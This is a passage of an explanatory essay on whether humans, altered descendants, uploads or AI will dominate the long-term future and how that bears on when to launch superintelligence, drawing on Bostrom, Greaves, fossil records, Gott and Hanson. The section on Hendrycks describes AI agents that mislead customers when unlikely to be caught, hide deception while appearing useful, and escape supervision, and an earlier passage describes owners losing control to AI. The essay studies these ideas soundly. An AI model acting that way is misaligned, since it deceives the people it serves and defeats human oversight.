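# Who will shape the long-term future: humans, their descendants, uploads or AI, and what that implies for risks taken today

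## What dominating the future means and which decisions depend on it

Humans run civilisation today, but over thousands or millions of years other kinds of mind may share that role or take it over. The candidates are biological humans, their altered descendants, human minds copied into computers, and artificial intelligence (AI) that isn't copied from a human mind. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers study which of these will shape the long-term future, and the answer matters for a decision that people alive now may have to make.

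The decision is when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field. It might cure ageing and most diseases, but it might also kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from people. Launching later gives safety researchers more time to work, which may lower the risk of disaster, but people go on ageing and dying in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the number of deaths during the wait at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, and compares the choice to a patient's decision about dangerous surgery for a fatal illness.

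Proposals for waiting range from weeks to an open-ended ban. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he also asks the industry to slow down. He thinks even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. He saw little sense in a pause in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. His sequel in November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a full stop infeasible and undesirable. By then Anthropic had delayed pretraining a new model by at least six weeks, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book Bostrom sets out to answer, want a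 global ban on advanced AI with no fixed end. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development, which they say the world lacks.

Whether any of these delays is worthwhile depends partly on who would dominate the future after an early or late launch, and on how much that matters compared with the lives of people alive today.

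### The four candidates

Biological humans are the familiar case. An essay in The Conversation imagines some of them living in the year one million and looking much as people do now. In its scenario, there are fewer of them, and most of the planet has returned to wilderness because farms and cities need so little land.

Descendants are beings descended from present humans by birth, including those altered by genetic or other technology. For example, each generation of a family might edit its genes, slow its ageing and add a few implants, until its members can no longer have children with neighbours who refused all of these changes. The essay predicts something like this on a large scale, with several "posthuman" species living alongside a species of holdouts who call themselves the real humans.

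An upload, also called an emulation or em, is a mind that runs on a computer and was made by copying the structure and activity of a particular human brain. A woman might have her brain scanned cell by cell, wake up as software, keep backup copies in case of accident, and travel to another planet as a radio signal.

Non-human AI is an artificial mind that engineers train or design without copying any particular brain. One example would be a distant successor of today's chatbots that runs a fleet of mining robots and designs its own replacement.

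These labels classify minds by origin, which gets harder to tell as time passes. Software updates can change uploads, so after a thousand updates the copied brain may explain very little about how the resulting mind thinks. A descendant who replaces failing brain tissue with chips, one small region at a time, could end up much like an upload without ever being copied. Some people call AI a descendant of humanity because today's systems learn from vast amounts of human writing. AI inherits human culture but isn't biologically descended from humans, and people disagree about whether culture is enough.

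### Three senses of "dominate"

Dominating the future can mean being most of the minds in it, holding most of its resources (energy, land, computers), or having one's values determine what happens. Humans seem to do all three today, at least if one counts only minds that can run a civilisation, so the differences are easy to miss.

If ten million humans own every data centre and power station in an economy where a trillion AI minds do the work, humans are one mind in a hundred thousand. They hold all the wealth, and as long as the AI workers do what they ask, human values still determine what gets built and which laws apply. But if the owners lose track of what their systems are doing and approve whatever the software proposes because they cannot check it, humans still legally own everything, while those choices follow whatever aims the AI systems happen to have.

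Humans could also survive with little power. The Conversation compares "natural" humans of the far future to the Amish, whose way of life the surrounding United States allows and protects. These humans would be few, control a small share of the world's energy, and govern little beyond their own villages. Their survival would depend on the goodwill of stronger neighbours. According to the essay, once the immediate threats are past, the most likely cause of human extinction is a lack of respect, tolerance and binding contracts between species.

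Much apparent disagreement about the future comes from mixing these senses. The same essay is forecasting numbers when it predicts that most minds will be software, on the ground that software minds need less matter and energy than bodies do. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, is about control, and calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Most minds could be software while people remain in control. A comparison with trilobites likewise concerns survival and abundance, and bears only indirectly on whose values win.

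Control includes both having human values determine what happens and being able to change course. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI warned, as quoted in The Business Times, that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. Human values might then determine every outcome for as long as the system served them, but people would have no way to correct it if they changed their minds.

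### Existential risk, extinction and replacement

Existential risk is the risk of an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Examples include a pandemic that kills everyone and a world dictatorship that never falls and keeps nearly all later people in misery. Bostrom's older definition, in *Existential Risks* (2002), refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" instead of "humanity". The difference matters because an AI that outlived humanity would also be Earth-originating intelligent life.

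Extinction ends a lineage, as the pandemic would. Replacement is an extinction or a loss of control after which other intelligent beings carry on civilisation. For example, AI systems might keep laboratories and power stations running after the last human has died, or while the surviving humans have no say. *Homo sapiens* could also disappear without extinction or replacement, by changing over many generations into what biologists would class as a new species.

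The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why the definition should not mention only the human species. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, because the universe will run down, so the definition has to specify *premature* extinction. Evolution into a new species is not a concern in itself. A takeover by AI need not be a catastrophe either, from an impartial point of view, if the AI has the features that made humans matter so much, which she takes to be intelligence and sentience (the capacity for experiences that go well or badly). Even a takeover by AI that felt nothing might not be a catastrophe if that AI went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. She therefore considers the definition "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", but finds it too narrow because it leaves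 out permanent dictatorship. Her later definitions depend on how much of the future's value an event destroys.

Most of the difficulty comes from her proviso. Experts disagree about when AI might become conscious, or whether it ever will, and a civilisation of machines without experience could look busy and prosperous from outside while nobody in it was better or worse off. Nor does everyone take an impartial point of view. Some readers will care about what The Conversation calls "the human project", an unbroken chain from palaeolithic ancestors onwards. They might welcome strange descendants and still think that uploads and AI break the chain.

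### Whose interests count

The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, it is a loss if a seventy-year-old woman dies a year before a cure that would have saved her, but no loss to anyone if a child who might have lived in the year 3000 never exists. The impersonal view also counts the interests of everyone who might come to exist. It can therefore favour a delay during which the woman dies, if the delay makes the child, and billions like that child, more likely to live.

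Very few future people "will exist whatever we choose". Which children are born depends on who meets whom and when, and Greaves notes that even trivial acts can change the identities of future people. If we launched superintelligence this decade, the people born would soon be different from those born if we waited thirty years. In practice, the person-affecting view therefore counts hardly anyone except people alive today.

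If a successful launch would prevent all deaths, about 62 million people die for each year it is delayed. With roughly eight billion people alive, a chance of extinction of about three-quarters of one per cent has the same expected death toll. Someone who counts only present people could treat these as similar losses. On the impersonal view, the risk of extinction may be enormously worse, because extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who would have come afterwards. This is clearest under totalism, which holds that a world is as good as the sum of the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. Greaves finds it less clear how bad extinction would be on person-affecting views, and she adds that people who give very strong priority to preventing suffering may doubt that it would be bad at all.

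*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence*, gives the usual argument from the person-affecting view to haste, which is that present people may die within the century and advanced technology may save them. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view in his 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, without claiming that it is correct. In his foreword to the online version, he explains that he had also planned an impersonal analysis but set it aside for length. Replying to readers, he described the person-affecting stance as a possible component of a more complex view, or one caucus in a "moral parliament". Someone who holds such a mixed view needs to decide how much weight to give the person-affecting part.

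### Two kinds of discounting

"Discounting" can refer to pure time preference or to an adjustment for the chance that a person will die before a benefit arrives. Bostrom models the two separately. Pure time preference, written ρ (rho), is the yearly rate at which a benefit counts for less only because it comes later. A benefit *t* years away has a weight of 1/(1 + ρ)^*t*. At 3 per cent, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, a year of healthy life fifty years from now counts for about 0.23 of a year today.

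The weight on present people, written *w*, is how much the prospects of people now alive, including the decision-maker, count in a decision. It does not depend on when they would benefit or be harmed. For example, a sixty-year-old official might think that her own survival and that of her contemporaries should not sway a choice that affects all later generations. This discount on personal stakes lowers *w*, so she gives proportionally less weight both to avoiding an illness next year and to living an extra century.

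Suppose that waiting does reduce the risk of disaster. Lowering *w* then gives the official more reason to wait, because the safety of later generations counts for more in her decision. A higher ρ makes her more impatient, which can favour either delay or haste. Bostrom finds that if advanced AI would only lengthen life, impatience favours delay, because she discounts most of the value of the distant centuries she stands to gain but almost none of the danger of dying in a failed launch. If life after the launch would also be sufficiently better than life before it, impatience favours haste, because she wants the better life to begin sooner. In that case, raising ρ and lowering *w* have opposite effects on when she launches.

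Pure time preference can defeat the purpose of a low *w*. The official may give her own stakes little weight for the sake of people who will live centuries from now. But if she discounts their welfare too, at 3 per cent a year, a benefit 500 years away keeps less than a millionth of its value.

A high *w* also affects which risks actors should accept, especially when the present person they value most is themselves. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles with artificial general intelligence (AI able to handle any intellectual problem that a human can) than would be rational for humanity. It infers that spreading AI safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because a safer system might tempt such actors to launch when they would otherwise have held back.

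### From forecasts to decisions

Forecasting who will probably control the future is the first step in deciding how much delay or danger is justified today. The decision also depends on how good that future would be, how much present people count compared with everyone who might come later, and how quickly waiting lowers the risk.

An answer at one step can change how much another step matters. In one possible takeover, every living person dies and conscious, flourishing AI minds inherit the Earth. Someone who takes the impersonal view and accepts Greaves's proviso may think this far less bad than an extinction that leaves nobody behind. On the person-affecting view the two are equally bad, because the same eight billion people die and the happiness of the AI minds does not count. Someone who holds this view can therefore be eager for early AI because of the medicine it could bring, but think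 a takeover no less bad if the successors flourish.

The value of a delay also depends on the forecast. If AI will end up in control whatever anyone does, a delay cannot keep humans in charge permanently, so it is useful only if it makes the handover safer or better. If the outcome is still open, a delay might determine who ends up in control.

How quickly the risk falls is a factual question that moral views can't settle. Amodei holds that the risk depends largely on the choices of builders and governments, and so isn't fixed in advance. If he is right, one year that researchers use well could do more to reduce the risk than ten that they waste. Waiting is also dangerous. Bostrom points out that a world without superintelligence still faces existential risk from other sources, and he expects that risk to grow as other powerful technologies arrive.

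## What the fossil record of lineages such as trilobites shows

One way to forecast who will control the far future is to look at what happened to earlier forms of life. If nearly every past lineage (a line of ancestors and their descendants) has died out or changed beyond recognition, and humans are a lineage like any other, then beings like us will probably not control the far future.

Some biologists treat human extinction as settled. *The existence of species rests on a metastable equilibrium*, an essay on how species form, puts the average lifetime of a mammal species at one million years and infers that all living species, "including our own, are bound for extinction". A forum post, *Excerpt from Ishmael by Daniel Quinn…*, makes a similar point with a story in which a jellyfish tells the history of life as a build-up to jellyfish. The post asks whether humans are at a similar moment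 on a much longer timeline.

A future without beings like us could be shaped by our altered descendants or by AI, or it could contain no intelligent life. Fossils are much better evidence about some of these outcomes than about others.

### Darwin's two predictions

In the last chapter of *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin predicted that "not one living species will transmit its unaltered likeness to a distant futurity", and that very few would leave any descendants in the far future. He based the second prediction on how biologists group living things, which he took to show that most species in each genus (a group of closely related species), and all the species in many genera, had left no descendants. Darwin Online's line-by-line comparison of the editions shows that he kept both predictions through the 1872 edition.

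A lineage can fulfil the first prediction without fulfilling the second, as humans would if they evolved into a new species.

The share of species with living descendants shrinks the further ahead one looks. *History is written by the victors* models an example group that arose 500 million years ago and has 10,000 living species. Each species lasts two million years on average, and new species form slightly faster than old ones disappear (0.5107 against 0.5 per species per million years). At these rates, a species has about a two-thirds chance of having any descendants after one million years, about one in six after ten million, and one in fifty after 500 million. The rates are only illustrative, but they suggest that Darwin's second prediction, that very few species will leave descendants, holds poorly over the next million years and well over the next few hundred million.

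### Trilobites, dinosaurs and extinct humans

Trilobites were sea animals related to insects and spiders. They lived from about 521 million to 252 million years ago, according to the American Museum of Natural History's *End of the Line*, and dominated the seas by 510 million years ago. Palaeontologists have named more than 22,000 species, as the curator Melanie Hopkins says in the museum's film *The Most Successful Animals You’ve Never Seen*. Trilobites lived in shallow and deep water, from the tropics to the poles.

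Trilobites declined over a long period. Hopkins told Live Science, in *Why did trilobites go extinct?*, that the first trilobites may have diversified so widely because they had few competitors. Competition and predation increased from about 485 million years ago, and some trilobites evolved harder shells or the ability to roll into a ball. About 444 million years ago, global cooling and falling sea levels cut the number of species from thousands to hundreds. Most of the major families survived, but trilobites never regained their former variety, possibly because competition kept increasing. A second mass extinction, beginning about 375 million years ago, left only one family.

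That family survived for more than 100 million years. Its last members were about a centimetre long on average but lived as far apart as present-day Hungary and Japan. Then volcanic eruptions in Siberia warmed the planet and acidified the oceans, and up to 95 per cent of marine species died out, including the trilobites. They left "no direct descendants", according to KQED's *The trouble with trilobites*.

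Trilobites lasted about 269 million years, about 900 times as long as the roughly 300,000 years *Homo sapiens* has existed. The human figure depends on which fossils count as modern. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites roughly 195,000-year-old remains from Ethiopia and roughly 315,000-year-old remains from Morocco with a more primitive braincase.

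This comparison is unfair to humans, though, because it sets one species against a whole class of animals, comparable to mammals. *Homo sapiens* is comparable to a single trilobite species. Trilobites lasted as long as they did because new species kept replacing old ones.

How long dinosaurs have lasted depends on whether their altered descendants count. In the museum's film, Hopkins says that trilobites were around for longer than dinosaurs, then corrects herself, saying that the two groups have lasted for about the same time if birds count as dinosaurs. An asteroid ended the age of the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago, but birds, one branch of the lineage, are still alive.

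Extinct hominins, the species more closely related to us than to chimpanzees, show that a lineage can contribute to the future without controlling any of it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. Neanderthals lasted about 300,000 years and left some genes in people alive today. They have descendants in that limited sense, but no Neanderthal population remains.

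### How long species last

Palaeontologists estimate how long a species lasted from the ages of the rocks in which its fossils first and last appear, but the dating is often imprecise. *Forty years later*, a review of research on mass extinctions, explains that the standard method assigns each origin and extinction to an interval of geological time. In the analysis that began this research, the intervals averaged 7.4 million years. If the median species lasts about two million years, around 90 per cent of the species alive at the start of such an interval will be gone by its end.

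| Group | Typical duration of a species, in millions of years |
|---|---|
| Hominins | 0.62, or 0.97 after correction for gaps in the record |
| Mammals | 1 |
| North American mammals of the last 66 million years | 2.3 |
| Flowering plants | 3 |
| Marine invertebrates | 5 to 10 |
| Cycads (palm-like plants) | 15 |

The hominin figures are medians from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. The figures for plants and North American mammals come from *Using the Fossil Record to Evaluate Timetree Timescales*, whose mammal average is based on more than 3,000 fossil species. The other two come from the ecologist Robert May's *Extinctions and the impact of Homo sapiens* (2012).

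These figures include species that evolved into new ones as well as species that died out. When a new feature appears in the fossils, palaeontologists generally name a new species, even if the animals are direct descendants of the old one. May calls the disappearance of the old name a "pseudo-extinction" and gives the example of the series of species from *Eohippus* to today's horse. Average durations are therefore good evidence that a species will not keep its present form for many millions of years, but weaker evidence that its lineage will end.

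Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that a constant risk of extinction fits the fossil evidence well for many groups. On that model, a species that has already lasted 300,000 years can expect as long a future as a new one, so a species is not "due" to disappear when it reaches the average lifespan.

Humans may also be unusual mammals. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that our large population, wide range and varied diet all lower the risk of extinction. Darwin likewise expected common and widespread species to prevail. However, *Abundance does not predict extinction risk in the fossil record* reports that large numbers did not lower the risk among marine plankton.

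### Gott's estimate from age alone

The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a way to predict how long something will last from its age alone. He thought of it at the Berlin Wall in 1969, as he recalls in *A grim reckoning* (1997). The wall was eight years old, and he had no reason to think he was visiting at a special point in its history, so he gave it a 50 per cent chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later.

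Gott (1993) applied the method to humanity in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*. The derivation takes two lines:

- If the present is a random moment in our species' total lifetime, there is a 95 per cent chance that between 1/40 and 39/40 of that lifetime has passed.
- If 1/40 has passed, the future is 39 times as long as the past; if 39/40 has passed, the future is 1/39 as long.

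If our species is 200,000 years old, Gott's rule gives a range of about 5,100 years to 7.8 million years for how much longer it will last. If it is 300,000 years old, the range is about 7,700 years to 11.7 million years. Gott presented his result as a warning, but his rule gives only about a 1 in 2,000 chance that our species will end within the next century.

The main objection is that age alone rarely justifies a prediction. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) illustrates this with dogs. At any moment, roughly half of all dogs are in the first half of their lives, but we know how long dogs usually live, so we would not give a particular 14-year-old dog an even chance of reaching 28. In 1999, Caves listed six dogs over ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, saying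 that his rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the full list of 24. All six dogs had died by 2008, so Caves would have won every bet.

Caves shows that once someone knows a thing's age, their prediction of how long it will last depends entirely on how likely they thought each total lifetime was beforehand. They rule out lifetimes shorter than the present age and keep the relative odds of the rest. This reproduces Gott's rule only if the prior probability of a total lifetime *T* is proportional to 1/*T*², which amounts to having no idea of any typical timescale. Gott replies that we have no statistics on the lifetimes of other intelligent species. But we do know how long mammal species last and that people are building technologies no earlier mammal had, and both are reasons to use more than age.

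Gott also argues against the hope that intelligent machines will give our lineage a billion-year future. If they did, nearly all intelligent observers would live after the machines arrived, so he asks why he lives before then. An essay on Edge, a website where scientists answer big questions, applies the same reasoning to humans and AI. It concludes that humans are very unlikely to last many millions of years, and that a much larger or longer-lived machine civilisation is very unlikely to replace them.

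If this argument is right, neither humans nor AI will dominate the very far future. But it requires us to treat ourselves as random members of a group that includes every intelligent machine. If machines have no experiences, it is unclear why they should belong to the group. According to the essay, people living ten thousand years ago would have reached a false conclusion by the same reasoning, although most people who ever live would be right.

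### Humans as a precedent for AI

The fossil evidence discussed so far concerns whether humans will last, not what might succeed them. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by kpurens, tries to draw evidence about AI from the same record. It interprets published research rather than collecting new data.

The post begins with Georges Cuvier, whose work on mammoth fossils established that species can go extinct. It then argues that humans caused extinctions on every continent they settled. kpurens considers climate change a poor explanation for the extinctions in the Americas because the animals there had survived many similar changes without major losses. The extinctions followed soon after people arrived and mostly affected large mammals that competed with them, directly or indirectly. kpurens infers from this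 that intelligent agents can outcompete other species and wipe them out, and that superintelligent AI might do the same to us.

The post ends with two exceptions. Africa lost far fewer of its large animals, which had evolved alongside humans, and dogs survived by partnering with people. Kpurens hopes humans can likewise adapt to AI or build a healthy relationship with it.

A commenter thought that extinct hominins made the case stronger, because our ancestors had displaced every other large-brained, social ape on our side of the split from chimpanzees, and AI would probably do the same to us if it became "ecologically competitive". Kpurens replied that the human fossil record was too fragmented, and too far outside their expertise, to include. The commenter's claim is also too strong, since its examples include *Ardipithecus* and *Homo habilis*, which disappeared long before *Homo sapiens*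 evolved. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say only that our lineage probably drove some hominin species to extinction.

The post shows that a more capable newcomer can be deadly without intending to exterminate anyone. But all its evidence comes from one kind of newcomer, so extinctions on several continents are not independent tests of what intelligence does. The hopeful examples also have limits. African animals had many generations to adapt to humans, and people may not get that long with AI. Dogs are numerous, but humans decide where most of them live and whether they breed, so in a future like theirs people would survive without controlling their own lives.

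### Choosing what to compare AI with

A reference class is a set of past events that a forecaster treats as similar to the event in question. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) compares several reference classes for the arrival of AI more capable than humans. When a far more capable species appears, it drives between 0 and 67 per cent of other species to extinction, depending on the measure. The weighted average is 6.7 per cent, or about 0.5 per cent with a geometric mean, which is less influenced by the highest values.

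The estimates differ for other classes. For known threats such as asteroids and engineered diseases, the estimated chance of human extinction over fifty years is at most 0.056 per cent. For inventions that once seemed threatening, the estimates range from 0.6 to 6.3 per cent, but they depend heavily on a statistical assumption because no invention has yet killed everyone.

Across all the classes, Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, so the choice of comparison can change the estimated risk more than a thousandfold. The estimates for the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control range from 5 to 60 per cent. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough, advises readers to adjust the numbers, and notes that the case for worry is stronger the more one relies on what humans did to other animals.

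None of these comparisons includes an earlier species with advanced technology, because we know of none. Trilobites could not edit their genes, copy their brains into computers, design their successors, or foresee a mass extinction and prepare for it. Technology could make humans safer than other species or expose them to dangers that no other species faced, and we cannot learn from fossils which effect is larger.

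The cause of an extinction also affects what replaces the species. A competitor that drives a species extinct takes its place, but after an outside shock the replacement may be a species that played no part in the extinction, as when mammals replaced the large dinosaurs after the asteroid. Trilobites probably suffered from both, since competition may have prevented their recovery before volcanoes killed the last of them. Hopkins considers it "almost impossible" to explain why a particular species died out when it did.

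An AI takeover would be more like losing to a competitor, except that humans would have built the competitor. Trilobites are therefore weak evidence that AI will replace humanity, though they are good evidence that early dominance does not last. Whether AI systems would outcompete humans or uploads depends on how selection works among digital minds, and whether such a replacement would be a loss is a moral question.

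We can also learn little from fossils about how quickly AI might take over from humans, because even a takeover that lasted five centuries would look instantaneous in most rocks. In *things usually end slowly*, Ollie argues from past extinctions and fallen empires that we should expect decline to take years, decades or millennia, not days or weeks. The Neanderthals, for example, disappeared some 17,000 to 24,000 years after their population peaked. Several people replied that AI and nuclear weapons work too differently from earlier causes of collapse for the comparison to hold. Ollie had low confidence in the argument and acknowledged that a decline lasting only months or years would not show up in the fossil record.

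### Natural extinction risk during a delay

The fossil record is more useful for estimating one risk of waiting to launch superintelligence, that a natural disaster wipes out humanity first. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put an upper limit on this risk. If the yearly chance of extinction is *μ*, the chance of surviving for *t* years is *e*^(−*μt*). At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, our species would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so they consider a risk that high almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about one in ten, so the true risk is probably even lower.

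Only a species that survived could make this calculation, so a long record of survival might just be luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this bias. In the simplest, the bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two, because if the risk were very high, the few species that developed science would usually have done so early and would see only a short record of survival. The bias becomes severe only if intelligence takes an almost fixed time to develop, which they find implausible.

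A natural extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 a year adds up to about 0.1 per cent over a century of waiting. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are therefore a poor reason to launch superintelligence sooner, unless the launch is already very safe.

The limit does not apply to dangers that our ancestors never faced. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. Even if only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their highest limit for natural causes. Any large existential risk during a delay must therefore come mainly from human technology, and the fossil record contains no examples for estimating that risk.

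## What theories of competition predict about humans, uploads and AI

Philosophers and economists have relied on theory to predict how humans would fare against minds that people can copy and redesign, because no earlier species faced such minds and fossils therefore offer no precedent. They argue from the physical properties of software, the logic of natural selection and the way markets set wages. Their arguments give good reasons to expect software minds to become more numerous and more productive than humans, but whether those minds would also decide what happens is less clear.

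### Physical advantages of software

Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future, predicts in The Conversation that most minds will be software. His first argument is about energy. People get theirs from food, and crops capture very little of the sunlight that falls on a field. A software mind needs only electricity and some rock to make microchips from, and it can save power by running slowly for part of the day. If computers become much more efficient, as Sandberg expects, the same amount of sunlight and material will support many more software minds than human ones.

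Software minds could probably also think and change millions of times faster than biological ones. At a million times human speed, a year of thought would take about half a minute. A company that needed another engineer could copy a software mind already trained as one, whereas a human engineer takes more than twenty years to grow up and train. The company could send the copy to another continent as data. Sandberg sees software minds' dependence on data centres as a weakness, because a software mind disappears if its data centre fails, while a human body is self-contained.

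This argument is about numbers and applies equally to uploads and non-human AI, so it gives no reason to expect one over the other. It also doesn't settle who would own the computers.

Computing power could also still grow a great deal. In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21 calculations per second and that one human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18. By those figures, the world's computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 of its eight billion human brains. But the same sources put the eventual limit near 10^54 calculations per second, so physics seems to leave plenty of room for Sandberg's forecast.

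### How selection acts on designed minds

Having an advantage doesn't explain how one kind of mind displaces another. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin, which together are enough for natural selection. They can be followed through an imaginary market for AI sales agents:

- **Variation.** One company's agent never misleads customers. Another company's agent misleads them when it is unlikely to get caught.
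- **Retention.** Next year's agents resemble this year's, because each company builds on what it already has.
- **Differential fitness.** The misleading agent sells more, so more businesses run copies of it.

After enough rounds most agents mislead customers, although nobody intended this. If misleading agents start as 1 per cent of the total and gain 10 per cent more copies than their rivals in each round, they reach 99 per cent after about 97 rounds. That would take about 2,400 years at the pace of human generations, but eight years if companies released a new version every month.

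Hendrycks points out that none of this depends on genes. He refers to the Price equation, a general description of how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In one common form it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(*f*, *z*)/f̄ + E(*f* × Δ*z*)/f̄

Here *z* is how strongly an agent shows the trait, *f* is how many copies it leaves, Δ*z* is how much those copies differ from the original, and a bar marks an average. The first term measures selection and is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The second measures changes during copying.

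In wild animals, mutations arise without regard to whether they help, so adaptation comes mostly from selection. Engineers can make the second term, the change from one version to the next, large and direct it with or against selection, for example by training every new version to be more honest than the last. If that change is larger than the effect of selection, honesty spreads even though it reduces sales. Exact copying makes the second term zero. If all the agents are also identical, the first term is zero as well, and the population stops changing.

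Hendrycks expects competition to defeat efforts to correct AI agents' behavior. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will usually do better for its owner. Companies that check every decision by hand will lose to companies that stop checking. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will tend to be selfish, meaning that they spread their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. One careful developer can't prevent this, because others will build less scrupulous agents.

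He also rejects the hope that AI systems would keep humans around for the variety of opinion they add. He writes that a jury often judges better than a single expert, but that adding toddlers to a jury of adults would not improve its judgment.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that AI development resembles domestication more than evolution in the wild. Breeders made dogs docile by choosing which ones had puppies, and AI developers and their customers can likewise choose obedient systems. The more control intelligent planners have over the process, the less reason there is to expect it to produce selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that escaped supervision and reproduced on their own could be very dangerous.

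The disagreement depends largely on how well the people choosing AI agents can observe their traits. A breeder notices when a dog bites, but a customer may not notice that an AI agent only appears useful, and Hendrycks lists appearing useful among the traits likely to spread. The comparison with dogs is a good one if developers can reliably detect deception. Otherwise, they may select for agents that hide it well. Hendrycks also accepts that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competition on which his forecast depends.

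### Competition that removes enjoyment or consciousness

Bostrom considers an even bleaker result of competition in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He describes two ways evolution could keep producing complex, intelligent systems while eliminating everything that makes them worth having.

In one scenario, uploads can buy mental abilities as services. An upload that is slow at arithmetic rents a faster module, then others for planning, negotiating and remembering. Each module makes it more productive, and uploads that do all their own thinking fall behind. Eventually only the modules remain, trading with one another, and none of them is conscious. This could happen only if efficient thinking doesn't require consciousness or produce it as a by-product, and nobody knows whether that is true.

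In the other scenario, minds stay conscious but do nothing except work. Humans evolved to enjoy music, jokes, play and love, presumably because these helped them survive or find mates. Bostrom sees no guarantee that they will go on helping. Some could survive as hard-to-fake displays of ability, much as a peacock displays its health with its tail. But minds that could inspect one another's records would have less need to demonstrate their abilities this way.

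A group can lose most of its influence by growing only slightly more slowly than its competitors. Suppose two groups of minds start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows by 5 per cent a year. The other spends a tenth of its gains on enjoyment and grows by 4.5 per cent. After a thousand years the second group holds less than 1 per cent of the total. It is far richer than when it started, so it need not die out, but it no longer has much influence over what the economy produces.

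Any group that gives up enjoyment for the sake of growth will gain on its rivals, so individual restraint can't solve the problem. Bostrom argues that under certain conditions the only remedy is a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. It could change which traits evolution favors by taxing minds that do nothing but compete, supporting those that lead worthwhile lives, or limiting copying. A singleton might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. The remedy is also dangerous, because a power strong enough to control evolution would be strong enough to become a permanent dictatorship.

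### Wages when workers can be copied

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson considers what would happen if uploads arrived before other AI of human ability. He applies ordinary supply and demand to workers whom anyone can copy. As long as an upload earns more than it costs to run, somebody profits by making another copy. Each copy adds to the supply of labour and pushes the wage down. Copying stops once the wage falls to the cost of running a copy.

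In the following invented example, running an upload for a year costs $10,000, and the wage for a certain kind of engineer halves each time the number of those engineers quadruples.

| Number of engineers | Yearly wage | Yearly profit on one more copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $80,000 | $70,000 |
| 4 million | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| 16 million | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 64 million | $10,000 | $0 |

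A human engineer who needs $25,000 a year for food and rent can no longer live on the wage by the time there are 16 million engineers. If hardware then became ten times cheaper, copying would resume until there were 6.4 billion engineers earning $1,000 each. Retraining helps only while there are jobs that uploads cannot do.

Humans in Hanson's world live on capital or transfers. Someone with $1 million in shares that pay 5 per cent would still receive $50,000 a year. Someone without savings would need money from the state, a charity or relatives.

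*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) summarises Hanson's population of uploads as mostly short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people. A world dominated by uploads could therefore have trillions of inhabitants but only a handful of original personalities.

*Superintelligence 18*, a guide to the chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about such an economy, explains that it would often be convenient to copy an upload for one job and then switch the copy off, which would in a sense kill a person. It is uncertain whether the copies would be happy. Employers would probably choose people who like working, and uploads would not suffer injuries, so they might enjoy their work even in a world with little else. That would be better than Bostrom's second scenario but still a narrow kind of life.

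By Hanson's reasoning, AI could also displace uploads. A copied brain includes circuits for balance, hunger and much else that an engineer at a virtual desk doesn't need. If an AI can do the same work with less computing, it can undercut uploads just as uploads undercut humans. Uploads would keep their jobs only until someone could build a cheaper mind, so their prospects depend partly on whether uploading or such an AI arrives first.

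### Labour's share under full automation

Restrepo reaches a less gloomy conclusion about wages. He assumes that AI can eventually do every job with a finite amount of compute (computing power), and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which need not. Bottleneck work includes producing energy and advancing science, while supplementary work might include live performance or hospitality.

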